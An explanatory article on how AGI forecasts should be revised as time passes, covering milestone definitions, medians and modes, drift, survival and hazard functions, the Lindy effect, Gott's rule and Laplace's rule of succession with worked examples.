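# How publicly stated AI timelines should change as time passes

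## What an AI timeline says and how it can change

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these forecasts. Forecasters usually make more than one over time.

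Suppose someone said in December 2016 that AGI was ten years away. It is now December 2026. They could say that AGI is due this month, that it is still ten years away, or that, after what they have seen in the past decade, they think it is further off, perhaps twenty years. They could also say that it has already come. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, for example, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believes his company has reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

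The right answer may depend on why the person said ten years. One forecaster in 2016 might have extrapolated the growth of computer power and found that it would reach some estimate of the human brain's power in 2026. Another might have felt that AGI was a hard but not hopeless research problem, and that ten years was a fair guess for problems of that kind. Both said "ten years" in 2016, but it is not obvious that both should say the same thing a decade later.

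Ten years was an early guess at the time. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. The average answer was 30 years among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. Individual answers varied widely, but the researchers seem not to have known this, since more than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical colleague.

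### The milestone

A timeline needs a milestone, which is the forecast event plus a definition that settles whether it has happened. AGI is a poor milestone unless the forecaster adds a definition, as events in 2026 showed. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, concluded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, test or threshold, and researchers have no generally accepted test.

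In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), Musser recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first. A 2016 forecast of "ten years" was therefore three years too late by the 2023 argument and right by Brockman's, while by Bach's standard AGI has not arrived.

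Timelines can differ by decades depending on which event they describe, even when a survey defines its terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. For the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work, it was 2116, 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two events for the same thing. Even with the same definition, changing how a question is framed can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all disagreement, though. The RAND researchers also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking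 at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Some forecasters have moved to narrower milestones. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, uses one called Automated Coder, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later and harder milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A person can consistently give one date for the first and a later date for the second. But if someone's milestone changed from "holds a convincing conversation" in 2016 to "does every job" in 2026, their 2026 date is a new forecast rather than a revision of the old one, and the difference between the two dates doesn't measure how much their view changed.

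### The probability distribution behind one number

A forecaster who names a single year for AGI has, or should have, a probability distribution behind it, which gives a probability for each year in which the milestone might arrive. Suppose that at the end of December 2026 a forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 14% in 2029, 11% in 2030 and 9% in 2031. The remaining 36% is split into 4% for each year from 2038 to 2042 and 16% for 2060. A real forecaster would spread that 36% over many more years, but using fewer keeps the arithmetic short.

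What is this person's timeline? There are at least three honest answers.

The mode is the most likely single year, 2028. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The probabilities add up to 44% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030, so the median falls in the middle of 2030. The mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. It is 2036, because the 16% on 2060 raises it a lot. The forecaster could truthfully give any of these three years as their timeline.

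The mean also becomes undefined if the forecaster assigns the 16% to "never", perhaps to account for a permanent ban or a catastrophe unrelated to AI, because "never" can't be averaged with years. The mode and the median don't change. One solution is to average only the cases in which the milestone does arrive, which gives a conditional mean of 2031. But the reported number then moves five years earlier even though the forecaster has become more doubtful about AGI.

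The online note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* works through these options and guesses that most people who quote a timeline mean the median. The guess is reasonable, since forecasting platforms and surveys that specify their measure tend to use the median. But one reader replied that he usually thinks in modes, which makes his timelines sound shorter. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures corrected several newspapers that had compared the group's old mode with a newer median. The same mistake would make the invented forecaster's timeline above appear to move two years, from 2028 to 2030, even though the forecaster had not changed their mind.

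The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The median wait is the time from today to that date, here about three and a half years. Neither measures how wide the distribution is. A forecaster who put all their probability between 2029 and 2031 could have the same median date but would be making a much bolder claim.

### Dates, waits and drift

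A forecaster can state the median as a date or as a wait. "By 2036" is a fixed-date forecast and "in ten years" is a fixed-wait forecast. In December 2026 they are the same forecast. By December 2030, anyone who repeats "by 2036" expects a wait of six years, while anyone who repeats "in ten years" means 2040. A later reader who doesn't know when the speaker made a fixed-wait forecast also can't tell which year it meant.

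Whichever form the forecaster prefers, the median wait can do three things as time passes. It can count down (shrink), hold steady, or recede (grow). Take a forecaster whose median date in December 2026 is December 2036, and who gives a new forecast four years later:

- Count down: the median date is still 2036, so the wait has gone from ten years to six.
- Hold steady: the median date has moved to 2040, so the wait is still ten years.
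- Recede: the median date has moved to 2042, so the wait has grown to twelve years.

Drift puts these on one scale. It is the number of years the median date moves per calendar year:

drift = (new median date − old median date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

The forecaster who counts down has a drift of 0 ÷ 4 = 0, the one who holds steady has 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the one who recedes has 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. The wait is the median date minus today's date, so it changes each year by the drift minus one. It shortens by a year every year at a drift of 0 and stays the same at a drift of 1.

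Values in between are common and easy to misread as delays. If the median date slips from 2036 to 2038 over those four years, the drift is 0.5. The date is later, but the wait has fallen from ten years to eight, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is closer than it was. Drift can also be negative. If the median date instead moves earlier, to 2034, the drift is −0.5 and the wait has fallen by six years, to four, although only four years have passed.

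If the person from 2016 meant "ten years" as a median, their median date was December 2026. Their drift over the decade is 0 if they say "due this month" today, 1 if they say "still ten years", and 2 if they say "twenty years".

### The survival function and the hazard rate

Statisticians already have a vocabulary for events that have not happened yet. They developed it for questions such as how long patients live after a diagnosis or how long a machine part runs before it breaks, so it sounds grim when applied to the arrival of a technology.

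The survival function, written S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. For an AI timeline it is the chance that the world is still waiting at that date. It starts at 100% today and can only fall or stay level. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened before that year begins. For the invented forecaster, the first five years look like this:

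| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Survival function at the end of the year | Hazard rate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 70% | 22% |
| 2029 | 14% | 56% | 20% |
| 2030 | 11% | 45% | 20% |
| 2031 | 9% | 36% | 20% |

The second and fourth columns are easy to confuse. In December 2026, the forecaster gives a 14% chance that the milestone will arrive in 2029 and a 70% chance that it won't arrive before then. The hazard rate for 2029 is the chance that the milestone arrives that year if it hasn't arrived earlier, which is 14/70, or 20%.

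The second column falls from 14% in 2029 to 9% in 2031 only because the milestone is more likely to have been reached before the later years. The hazard rate stays at about 20% throughout, so the fall doesn't mean that the forecaster expects progress to slow down.

The table also shows the median date, which is when the survival function falls below 50%, some time during 2030. If the forecaster moves 16% of the probability to "never", the survival function levels off at 16%. A forecaster who gave "never" more than 50% would have no median date but could still have a sensible hazard rate for next year.

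Hazard rates can take almost any shape. Engineers often describe a "bathtub" curve for machine parts, with many failures among new parts, few in middle life, and more again as they wear out. A forecaster who expects a particular breakthrough around 2035 would have a low rate now and a high one then. A forecaster with no view about which year is special might keep the rate flat.

### Non-arrival and other news

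Between December 2016 and December 2026, two kinds of information reached the person who had said "ten years".

One was the fact that the milestone had not happened yet. Suppose this person had spent the decade at a polar station without outside contact, and on the way home learned only that AGI had not arrived. They would know nothing about language models, chip factories or investment in AI companies. They would still have to change their forecast, because they had thought AGI might arrive in the years that have now passed, and it did not. They could work out the new forecast from the one they made in 2016, without any new opinion about AI.

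The other kind of evidence is everything besides non-arrival, including new models, test results, investment, failed projects, laws, and arguments that the forecaster had not thought of. It can move a median date either way. In the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated Coder had not arrived in those months, but he moved the date because of other evidence, including results from the evaluator METR. METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete, and its newer results showed that length doubling faster than he had assumed. A contributor to the online thread *Has anyone increased their AGI timelines?* lengthened his timeline. In 2016 he felt that AGI was near enough to found a startup that would build a safe version before 2030. After studying the problem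 for a couple of years, he decided that he had been wrong and shut the project down, before any deadline had passed.

In practice, forecasters receive both kinds of information together, and when they announce a new date they rarely explain how much of the change came from each. Separating the two requires defining the milestone in advance. Otherwise, one person at the harbour could tell the traveller from the polar station that there is no AGI so far, while another could say that AGI arrived in September.

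## What the passing of time alone does to a forecast

The traveller from the polar station, who learned only that AGI had not arrived, can update an old forecast with one division.

The invented forecaster of December 2026 gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and 11% in 2030. If 2027 passes without it, the probabilities of everything that can still happen add up to only 90%. An uneventful 2027 is no reason to favour one later year over another, so the forecaster should divide each remaining probability by 0.9, which keeps their proportions and brings the total back to 100%. The chance for 2028 rises to about 22%, for 2029 to 16% and for 2030 to 12%.

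Those three add up to 50%, so the median date is now the end of 2030, whereas a year earlier it was the middle of 2030. Over that year the median date moved later by about half a year, a drift of roughly one half, and the median wait shrank from about three and a half years to three.

### Conditioning on non-arrival

The survival function turns this into a general formula. Let S be the survival function on the day of the original forecast. If t years go by without the milestone, the new survival function at any later time T is

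S(T) ÷ S(t)

In the example, S(t) is 90% at the end of 2027 and S(T) is 45% at the end of 2030, so S(T) ÷ S(t) is 45 ÷ 90, or 50%. *Percentile Residual Life Orders* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and colleagues, 2008) uses the same formula for residual life, the time a machine part or a patient has left after lasting until t. The paper's "median residual life" is the median wait.

Non-arrival alone can therefore never move the median date earlier. A forecaster whose median does move earlier must have changed it for some other reason. Updating on non-arrival divides the chance of still waiting on any later date by S(t), which is at most 1, so that chance rises or stays the same. The chance of still waiting on the old median date was 50% and is now at least 50%, so the new median date is the same or later. The same goes for every other percentile.

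Conditioning also leaves the hazard rate for every future year unchanged. The invented forecaster's hazard rate for 2029 was 14/70, or 20%. After an uneventful 2027, both numbers grow by the same factor, to 15.6 and 77.8, so their ratio is still 20%. The forecaster's probabilities for later years rise only because 2027 has been ruled out, not because they have changed their mind about those years.

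Anyone who has the percentiles of a forecast can update its median without knowing its formula. If the original forecast put a probability of p% on the period that has now passed without the event happening, the new median date is the (50 + p/2)th percentile of the original. The invented forecaster had put 10% on 2027, so the new median is the old 55th percentile, which is the end of 2030. If forecasters reach their own median date and the event hasn't happened, p is 50, so their new median should be their old 75th percentile.

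### The hazard today and the hazard at the median date

The median date can't move earlier, but the wait can still shrink, hold steady or grow, depending on the shape of the curve. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, reads the median wait off a graph of the survival function. Start at today's point on the curve and follow it until its height has fallen by half. The horizontal distance between the two points is the median wait. In symbols, if m is the median wait after t years,

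S(t + m) = S(t) ÷ 2

As time passes, both points slide to the right. Drift is the speed of the far point compared with the near one, and a little calculus gives it. Write D for the median date, t + m, and differentiate both sides with respect to t:

S′(D) × dD/dt = S′(t) ÷ 2

The hazard rate now has to apply to an instant and not to a whole year. It is the share of the remaining survival probability that disappears per year at that moment, h(t) = −S′(t) ÷ S(t). (For small rates this is close to the yearly chance: a rate of 0.07 means a 6.8% chance over a year.) So −S′(t) equals h(t) × S(t). In the same way −S′(D) equals h(D) × S(D), which is h(D) × S(t) ÷ 2 because the curve has halved by then. Substituting both gives

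h(D) × S(t) ÷ 2 × dD/dt = h(t) × S(t) ÷ 2

and after cancelling,

dD/dt = h(t) ÷ h(D)

The drift that comes from time alone equals the hazard rate today divided by the hazard rate at the median date.

The result can be seen on a graph of the hazard rate over the coming years. *Key Functions in Survival Analysis* gives the accumulated hazard as minus the logarithm of S, so the area under the curve between two dates determines the factor by which survival falls between them. Survival halves between today and the median date, so the area between them is always the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Each passing day removes a sliver of area at the near end, and the median date has to move later until an equal sliver is added at the far end. If the hazard rate is three times as high at the median date as it is today, the median date moves only a third of a day for each day that passes.

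There are three cases:

- If the forecaster expects a higher hazard rate at the median date than today, drift is below 1 and the wait shrinks, in a partial countdown.
- If the two rates are equal, drift is 1 and the wait holds steady.
- If the forecaster expects a lower rate at the median date than today, drift is above 1 and the wait recedes.

Whether the median wait is shrinking at a given moment depends only on the hazard rate today and at the median date. A hazard rate that always rises guarantees that the wait always shrinks, but the wait can also shrink while the rate dips, as long as the rate is higher at the median date than today. *The Decreasing Percentile Residual Life Aging Notion* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Shaked, 2010) studies this relationship for percentiles in general.

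If a forecaster quotes a mean instead, the drift of the mean date is today's hazard rate multiplied by the mean wait. With a flat rate of 5% a year, the mean wait is 20 years, so the drift is again 0.05 × 20 = 1.

### Three forecasters who all say "ten years"

Three people each say today that their median wait for an AI milestone is ten years. Five years pass without it arriving, and none of them hears any other news.

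Three people can each give AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone within ten years and still have different survival functions S(t), the probability that the milestone hasn't been reached after t years. The first thinks AI is nowhere near the milestone yet but is moving towards it. This person's hazard rate, the yearly rate of arrival given that it hasn't happened yet, starts at zero and rises in proportion to time, which gives S(t) = 2^(−(t/10)²), a Weibull distribution with shape 2. The second thinks the chance stays the same every year until the milestone is reached, which gives the exponential distribution S(t) = 2^(−t/10), with a constant hazard rate of 6.9% a year. The third thinks the present burst of effort may well succeed soon, and that if it doesn't, the problem is probably hard. This gives S(t) = 10/(10 + t), with a hazard rate that falls from 10% a year at the start to 5% after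 ten years.

After five uneventful years, the survival curve for the forecaster with the rising rate is at S(5) = 84%. It falls to half of that, 42%, when (t/10)² = 1.25, which is 11.2 years after the original forecast, so the median remaining wait is 6.2 years. The curve for the flat rate is at 71% after five years and reaches 35% at year 15, a wait of 10 years. The curve for the falling rate is at 67% and reaches 33% at year 20, a wait of 15 years.

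| Hazard rate | Chance given to the first five years | Median wait at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | Drift over the first 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 16% | 10 years | 6.2 years | 4.1 years | 0.24 |
| Flat | 29% | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Falling | 33% | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 2 |

Five years later, the three forecasters answer "six", "ten" and "fifteen" because their original forecasts differed, which their shared median hid. All three got the same information, that nothing had happened, and updated on it correctly. A listener could easily but wrongly conclude that one had become more optimistic and another less.

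The drift of the forecaster with the rising hazard rate grows over time rather than staying at 0.24. It starts at zero, because today's hazard rate is zero, and reaches 5/11.2, or 0.45, by year five and 0.71 by year ten. The forecast time remaining therefore shrinks by almost a full year per year at first, and by less each year after that.

Mathematicians call a flat rate memoryless. Ord's example is a radioactive particle, whose expected remaining life doesn't depend on its age. The falling curve belongs to a family called Pareto distributions of the second kind, and *The Median Residual Lifetime* proves that these are the only curves whose median wait grows in a straight line. They also arise when someone believes in a flat rate but isn't sure how high it is. This forecaster couldn't have quoted a mean, because the curve's tail is so heavy that the mean wait is infinite. Franco-Pereira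 and Lillo's 2008 paper notes that the mean may not exist for heavy-tailed distributions, and gives this as one reason to work with percentiles.

### A forecast by presidential term

The same arithmetic works on real forecasts, though they rarely follow a neat formula. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published in March 2026, Ord splits Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI by US presidential term, with a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord adds that the forecast leaves a 10% chance of a wait longer than 25 years. From these figures one can calculate the survival function at the end of each period and the yearly hazard rate that would produce it.

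| Period | Probability | Survival function at the end | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 37% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 24% | 10% |
| January 2037 to March 2051 | 14% | 10% | 6% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each term, the median date is July 2031. The current term accounts for 28%, so reaching 50% takes 22 of the next term's 35 points, or about two and a half of its four years.

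If no such AI exists by January 2029, the remaining 72% becomes the new 100%. The new median is the date when the original probability that no such AI exists falls to 36%, half of 72%. That probability is still 37% in January 2033. The original forecast assigns 13 points to the following term, so at an even rate the last point takes a bit under four months, which puts the new median in May 2033.

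| | March 2026 | January 2029, no arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | July 2031 | May 2033 |
| Median wait | 5 years 4 months | 4 years 4 months |
| Chance of arrival by January 2033 | 63% | 49% |

Two years and ten months have passed and the wait is one year shorter, so the drift is about 0.6. That is close to the 11 ÷ 15, or about 0.7, that we would expect from the hazard rates.

The even spread is a rough assumption, but the starting date can be checked. AI Futures gave Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for this milestone as December 2030, seven months earlier than the even spread's July 2031. His forecast peaks in 2028 and then declines, so more of the next term's 35% belongs in its early years. The new median date depends much less on the assumption, because it is reached after only one of the following term's thirteen points. It must fall after January 2033, and it falls before May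 if the probability is concentrated early in that term too. Starting from December 2030, the wait shrinks from four years nine months to between four years and four years four months. So the real forecast probably counts down by only five to nine months in almost three years, even less than the even spread implies.

The wait would shrink a little at first, then start to grow after 2029, even though the forecaster had not changed their mind. It would grow because the current hazard rate would then be the second term's 15%, while the rate at the median date would be 10% or less. If January 2033 also came without the milestone, the new median date would be the original forecast's 81st or 82nd percentile. Interpolating between January 2037 and March 2051 puts that around 2041 or 2042, a wait of eight or nine years.

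Time alone would have pushed this forecast slightly later, but the forecasters also got news. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The forecast that Ord described had given it 28% by January 2029. Since the eight months between March and November could only have pushed the dates later, evidence must account for the whole shift to earlier dates and for offsetting that small delay. The forecasters name a report by METR on the speed of AI progress at Anthropic as the most important single piece of evidence.

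### Must an honest forecaster count down?

Many people feel that a forecast of "ten years" made in 2026 should become "five years" in 2031, and that anyone who says something else is dodging. Ord notes that academics may hope people will hear a named year as a median, but that most hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* says that Elon Musk claimed almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was a year away, and the reader now suspects that tech CEOs always say an AI breakthrough is the same number of years away.

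In a full countdown, the median date doesn't move, so its drift is zero. By the hazard rule, this requires today's hazard rate to be zero or tiny compared with the rate at the median date. For the countdown to continue year after year, the forecaster must have nearly ruled out arrival in each of those years. The percentile shortcut also shows this, because if the forecast put a p percent chance on the years that have passed, the median moves to the original forecast's (50 + p/2)th percentile, which is close to the old median only if p is close to zero.

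Some forecasts count down almost year for year until the expected date is near. Suppose someone's forecast for the milestone is a bell curve centered ten years from now, with a standard deviation of one year. If the milestone hasn't arrived, their median date hardly moves for the first seven years, so the median wait shrinks by about a year each year. After nine years the median wait is 1.2 years, rather than the one year a strict countdown would give. After ten years it is eight months rather than zero. Even a forecaster this sure of the date has to push it back at the end, because they had put half their probability on later dates.

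The one exception is that a large probability on a single day can keep the median fixed, even if the forecaster thinks early arrival is quite possible. Someone who gives a 20% chance to the months before a scheduled launch and 40% to launch day itself will keep launch day as their median until it comes. This exception doesn't apply to AGI, which has no scheduled launch day.

Published AI forecasts are nowhere near ruling out early arrival. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each published a distribution for Automated Coder, on the assumption that companies go as fast as they can:

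| | 10% chance by | Median date | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

If their date in the first column arrived without an Automated Coder, each forecaster would have to move their median to their old 55th percentile. The size of that move depends on the tail. The 40 percentage points between the median and the 90th percentile cover 29 months in Kokotajlo's forecast and almost 41 years in Lifland's. If those points were evenly spread, the five from the 50th to the 55th percentile would cover under four months for Kokotajlo and about five years for Lifland. Real tails are thickest near the median, so both moves would be smaller, especially Lifland's, but his median would still move much further than Kokotajlo's.

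Ord's own forecast is for "transformative" AI, roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with about a 1 in 5 chance in the next five years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. If it hasn't arrived by 2031, his new median is his old 60th percentile. The wait will be shorter than the original 12 years only if that percentile falls before 2043. He doesn't state the percentile, but interpolating on a logarithmic scale between his median and his 90th percentile gives about 2046. On these numbers, he could honestly forecast a 12-year wait in 2026 and a 15-year wait in 2031.

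A forecaster who quotes the mode, the single most likely year, does count down exactly until that year passes. Conditioning on the milestone not having happened yet multiplies the chances of all the remaining years by the same factor, so the most likely year stays the same until it has passed. Kokotajlo's forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, as Ord presents it, peaks in 2028 and falls from there on. If 2028 passes without the milestone, the most likely year becomes 2029, and if 2029 also passes without it, 2030, and so on. Someone with that forecast who always names the mode would count down to 2028 and then say "next year" every year, without contradicting themselves.

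A constant median wait of one year is coherent, but that doesn't justify the driving predictions if "a year away" was meant as a median. Each prediction then gave a 50% chance of success within the year, and the chance of missing ten times in a row at that rate is 1 in 1,024. A forecaster with a constant ten-year median would have had a 50% chance of seeing no success over the same decade, so the decade would be hardly any evidence against that forecast. Conditioning alone doesn't account for this difference, because it takes the original forecast's hazard rate as given. After ten misses at 50% a year, it is reasonable to doubt the 50% estimate.

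## The Lindy effect and the case for a receding date

Dividing by the survival function assumes that the forecaster had the right hazard rates all along and only needs to cross out the years that have gone by. But nobody knows the yearly chance of AGI. A forecaster who is unsure of it can learn something about it from a year in which nothing happens, and this leads to an argument that the date should recede:

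1. The yearly chance of AGI is unknown. It could be 10%, 1% or much less.
2. A year without AGI is more likely if the chance is low than if it is high, so each such year is evidence that the chance is low.
3. A lower yearly chance means a longer wait, so the expected wait grows with every year that AGI fails to arrive.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If nothing happens, Bayes' rule gives the following numbers.

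| Years without arrival | Belief that the chance is 10% | Average yearly chance | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | 17 years |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% | 38 years |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% | 55 years |
| 50 | 1% | 1.1% | 68 years |

In the first decade the median date moves 30 years later, or about three years for each year that passes. The true chance stays the same, whichever of the two it is. The flat-rate forecaster who always says "ten years" differs from this one only in being sure of the rate.

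### Ord's mathematics of the Lindy effect

This pattern is called the Lindy effect, in which the longer some things have lasted, the longer they can be expected to continue. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after Lindy's, a delicatessen in an anecdote about predicting the rest of a comedian's career. The writer Nassim Taleb popularized it with the example of books. A book that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty, and if it lasts ten more, for another fifty after that.

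People use the name for claims of different strength, which Ord separates. In the broad version, the expected remaining life grows with age, and any steadily falling hazard rate produces it. In the narrow version, the remaining life equals the age so far. That requires a Pareto distribution, whose survival function falls as a power of time:

S(t) = (a ÷ t)^α

Here a is the age already reached and α sets how fast the curve falls. The value of α is 2 if the mean remaining life always equals the age, and 1 if the median remaining life does. So "it will last about as long again" is ambiguous unless the speaker says whether it refers to the mean or the median. With α = 1, the chance of lasting to twice the present age is 1/2, to three times 1/3, and to four times 1/4.

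The effect doesn't require the thing to grow sturdier, or AGI to get harder. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant k, and the forecaster considers every value of k from 0 up to some ceiling K equally likely. For each k the survival function is e^(−kt), and the average over all of them is

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ (Kt)

As t grows, the exponential term approaches zero, leaving 1 ÷ (Kt), a Pareto curve with α = 1. The forecaster's effective hazard rate is then about 1/t. With a ceiling of 10% a year, the effective rate starts at 5% and falls to about 1.4% after 70 uneventful years. The median date is 2t, so by the hazard rule the drift is 1/t divided by 1/(2t), or 2.

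A comment on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects to forecasts of this kind because the field has more researchers, money and computing power than it used to, so the chance of AGI can't be constant. Ord's result partly answers this objection. He lets the hazard rate rise as a power of time, kt^β, with the scale k still unknown, and the curve in the long run is again a Pareto, now with α = β + 1. If the rate rises in proportion to time, the median wait approaches 41% of the time elapsed. After 70 years that is 29 years, and it still grows by about five months a year. If the rate rises as the cube of time, the wait is 19% of the time elapsed, or 13 years. A rising rate therefore makes the wait much shorter and slows its growth, but the date keeps receding as long as the forecaster doesn't know the scale.

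The Lindy effect fails in two cases. The first is when the hazard rate rises exponentially or faster. Ord suggests that this is why human lifespans don't show the effect, since the risk of death rises exponentially in later life. The second is when the forecaster is certain that the rate is above some floor. The forecaster in the table can't go below 1% a year, so their median wait levels off at 69 years. Someone certain that the yearly chance of AGI is at least 5% can never honestly give a median wait of more than about 14 years, however long AGI takes.

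### Gott's argument from a random moment

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same curve without hazard rates. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special point in the Wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half of it. In that case the Wall would last another 2.7 to 24 years, which is between a third of its age and three times its age. It fell 20 years later, and Gott then published the method.

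The 95% version of Gott's rule puts a thing's remaining life between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the predicted range. The range was correct for 94% of 313 world leaders.

AI research is now 70 years old, so the method gives a 50% chance that AGI is between 23 and 210 years away, and a 95% chance that it is between 1.8 and 2,730 years away. Such wide ranges are easy to get right. Ord shows that predicting something will last as long again as it already has is calibrated for almost anything, meaning that the prediction is too high as often as too low across a whole population at every age. This is true even for people, though the method is plainly unsuited to them because it gives a two-year-old another two years and a 90-year-old another 90.

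The method also assumes that people ask the question at random moments. Many more people in 2026 ask when AGI will arrive than did in 1976, partly because AI systems have improved. If interest grows as a milestone gets closer, a typical person asking about it is nearer the end of the wait than the beginning.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of a starting year

Forecasters who want a number usually use an older model from Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which balls are drawn from an urn with an unknown share of black balls and every share is equally likely beforehand. If the first n draws are all white, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). For AGI, each year of research counts as a draw and AGI as the black ball. After n years without AGI, the chance of no AGI in the next m years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This falls to one half when m is n + 1, so the median remaining wait is one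 year longer than the wait so far.

The table counts years up to the end of 2026 and assumes that AGI has not arrived, which Huang and Brockman would dispute.

| Count from | Years without AGI | Chance next year | Median wait | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945, first digital computer | 81 | 1/83 | 82 years | 11% |
| 1956, the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field | 70 | 1/72 | 71 years | 12% |
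| 2000, when computing power on the scale of a brain became affordable | 26 | 1/28 | 27 years | 27% |
| 2012, the start of the boom in deep learning | 14 | 1/16 | 15 years | 40% |

From any of these starting points, another year without AGI makes the median date two years later, because the time elapsed and the median remaining wait each grow by a year. Counting from 1956, the median date is 2097 now and will be 2099 in December 2027 if AGI has not arrived. Counting from 2012, it is 2041 now and will be 2043 then.

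The estimate depends heavily on the starting year. Moving it from 1956 to 2012 cuts the wait from 71 years to 15, and the rule doesn't specify which year to use. Researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, which favours the early date. The case for 2012 is that failure with the tiny computers of the 1960s is weak evidence about the chances with today's. But starting in 2012 means ignoring the previous 56 years entirely, and starting in 1956 means giving a year in 1965 the same weight as a year in 2025.

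The rule also depends on how the forecaster slices time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region with no earthquakes for ten years. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while a colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil replace the rule with a formula that gives the same answer for any slicing. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing happens in the next t years is

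1 ÷ (1 + t/T)

This is Gott's curve again, and the median wait is exactly T. Counting from 1956, the median falls from 71 years to 70, so how finely time is sliced hardly matters for AGI today.

A worse fault is that the rule assumes every probability is equally likely beforehand. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* limits the rule to cases where there is no reason to think one rate more plausible than another, and notes that Laplace's own example, whether the sun will rise tomorrow, is not such a case for anyone who knows some physics. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that many processes rarely succeed, so a chance between 0 and 0.01% is more plausible than one between 34.56% and 34.57%. Under this assumption, the rule would have required someone at Dartmouth in 1956 to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten.

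### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson tried to repair this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, rather like the traveller at the polar station. Every year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI. The person's forecast depends on four inputs:

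- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, which expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone tried. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes sets how quickly failures wear that first estimate down. A low number means that the estimate was weak to begin with.
- The regime start-time is the year from which failures count.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

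If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the number of virtual successes is v and n attempts have failed, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule. If N is 100, the chance of success in the first year is 1%. After 100 years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/200 with one virtual success (v = 1), 1/110 with v = 10 and 1/1,100 with v = 0.1. Davidson thought the update was too small with v = 10 and too large with v = 0.1, and mostly used v = 1.

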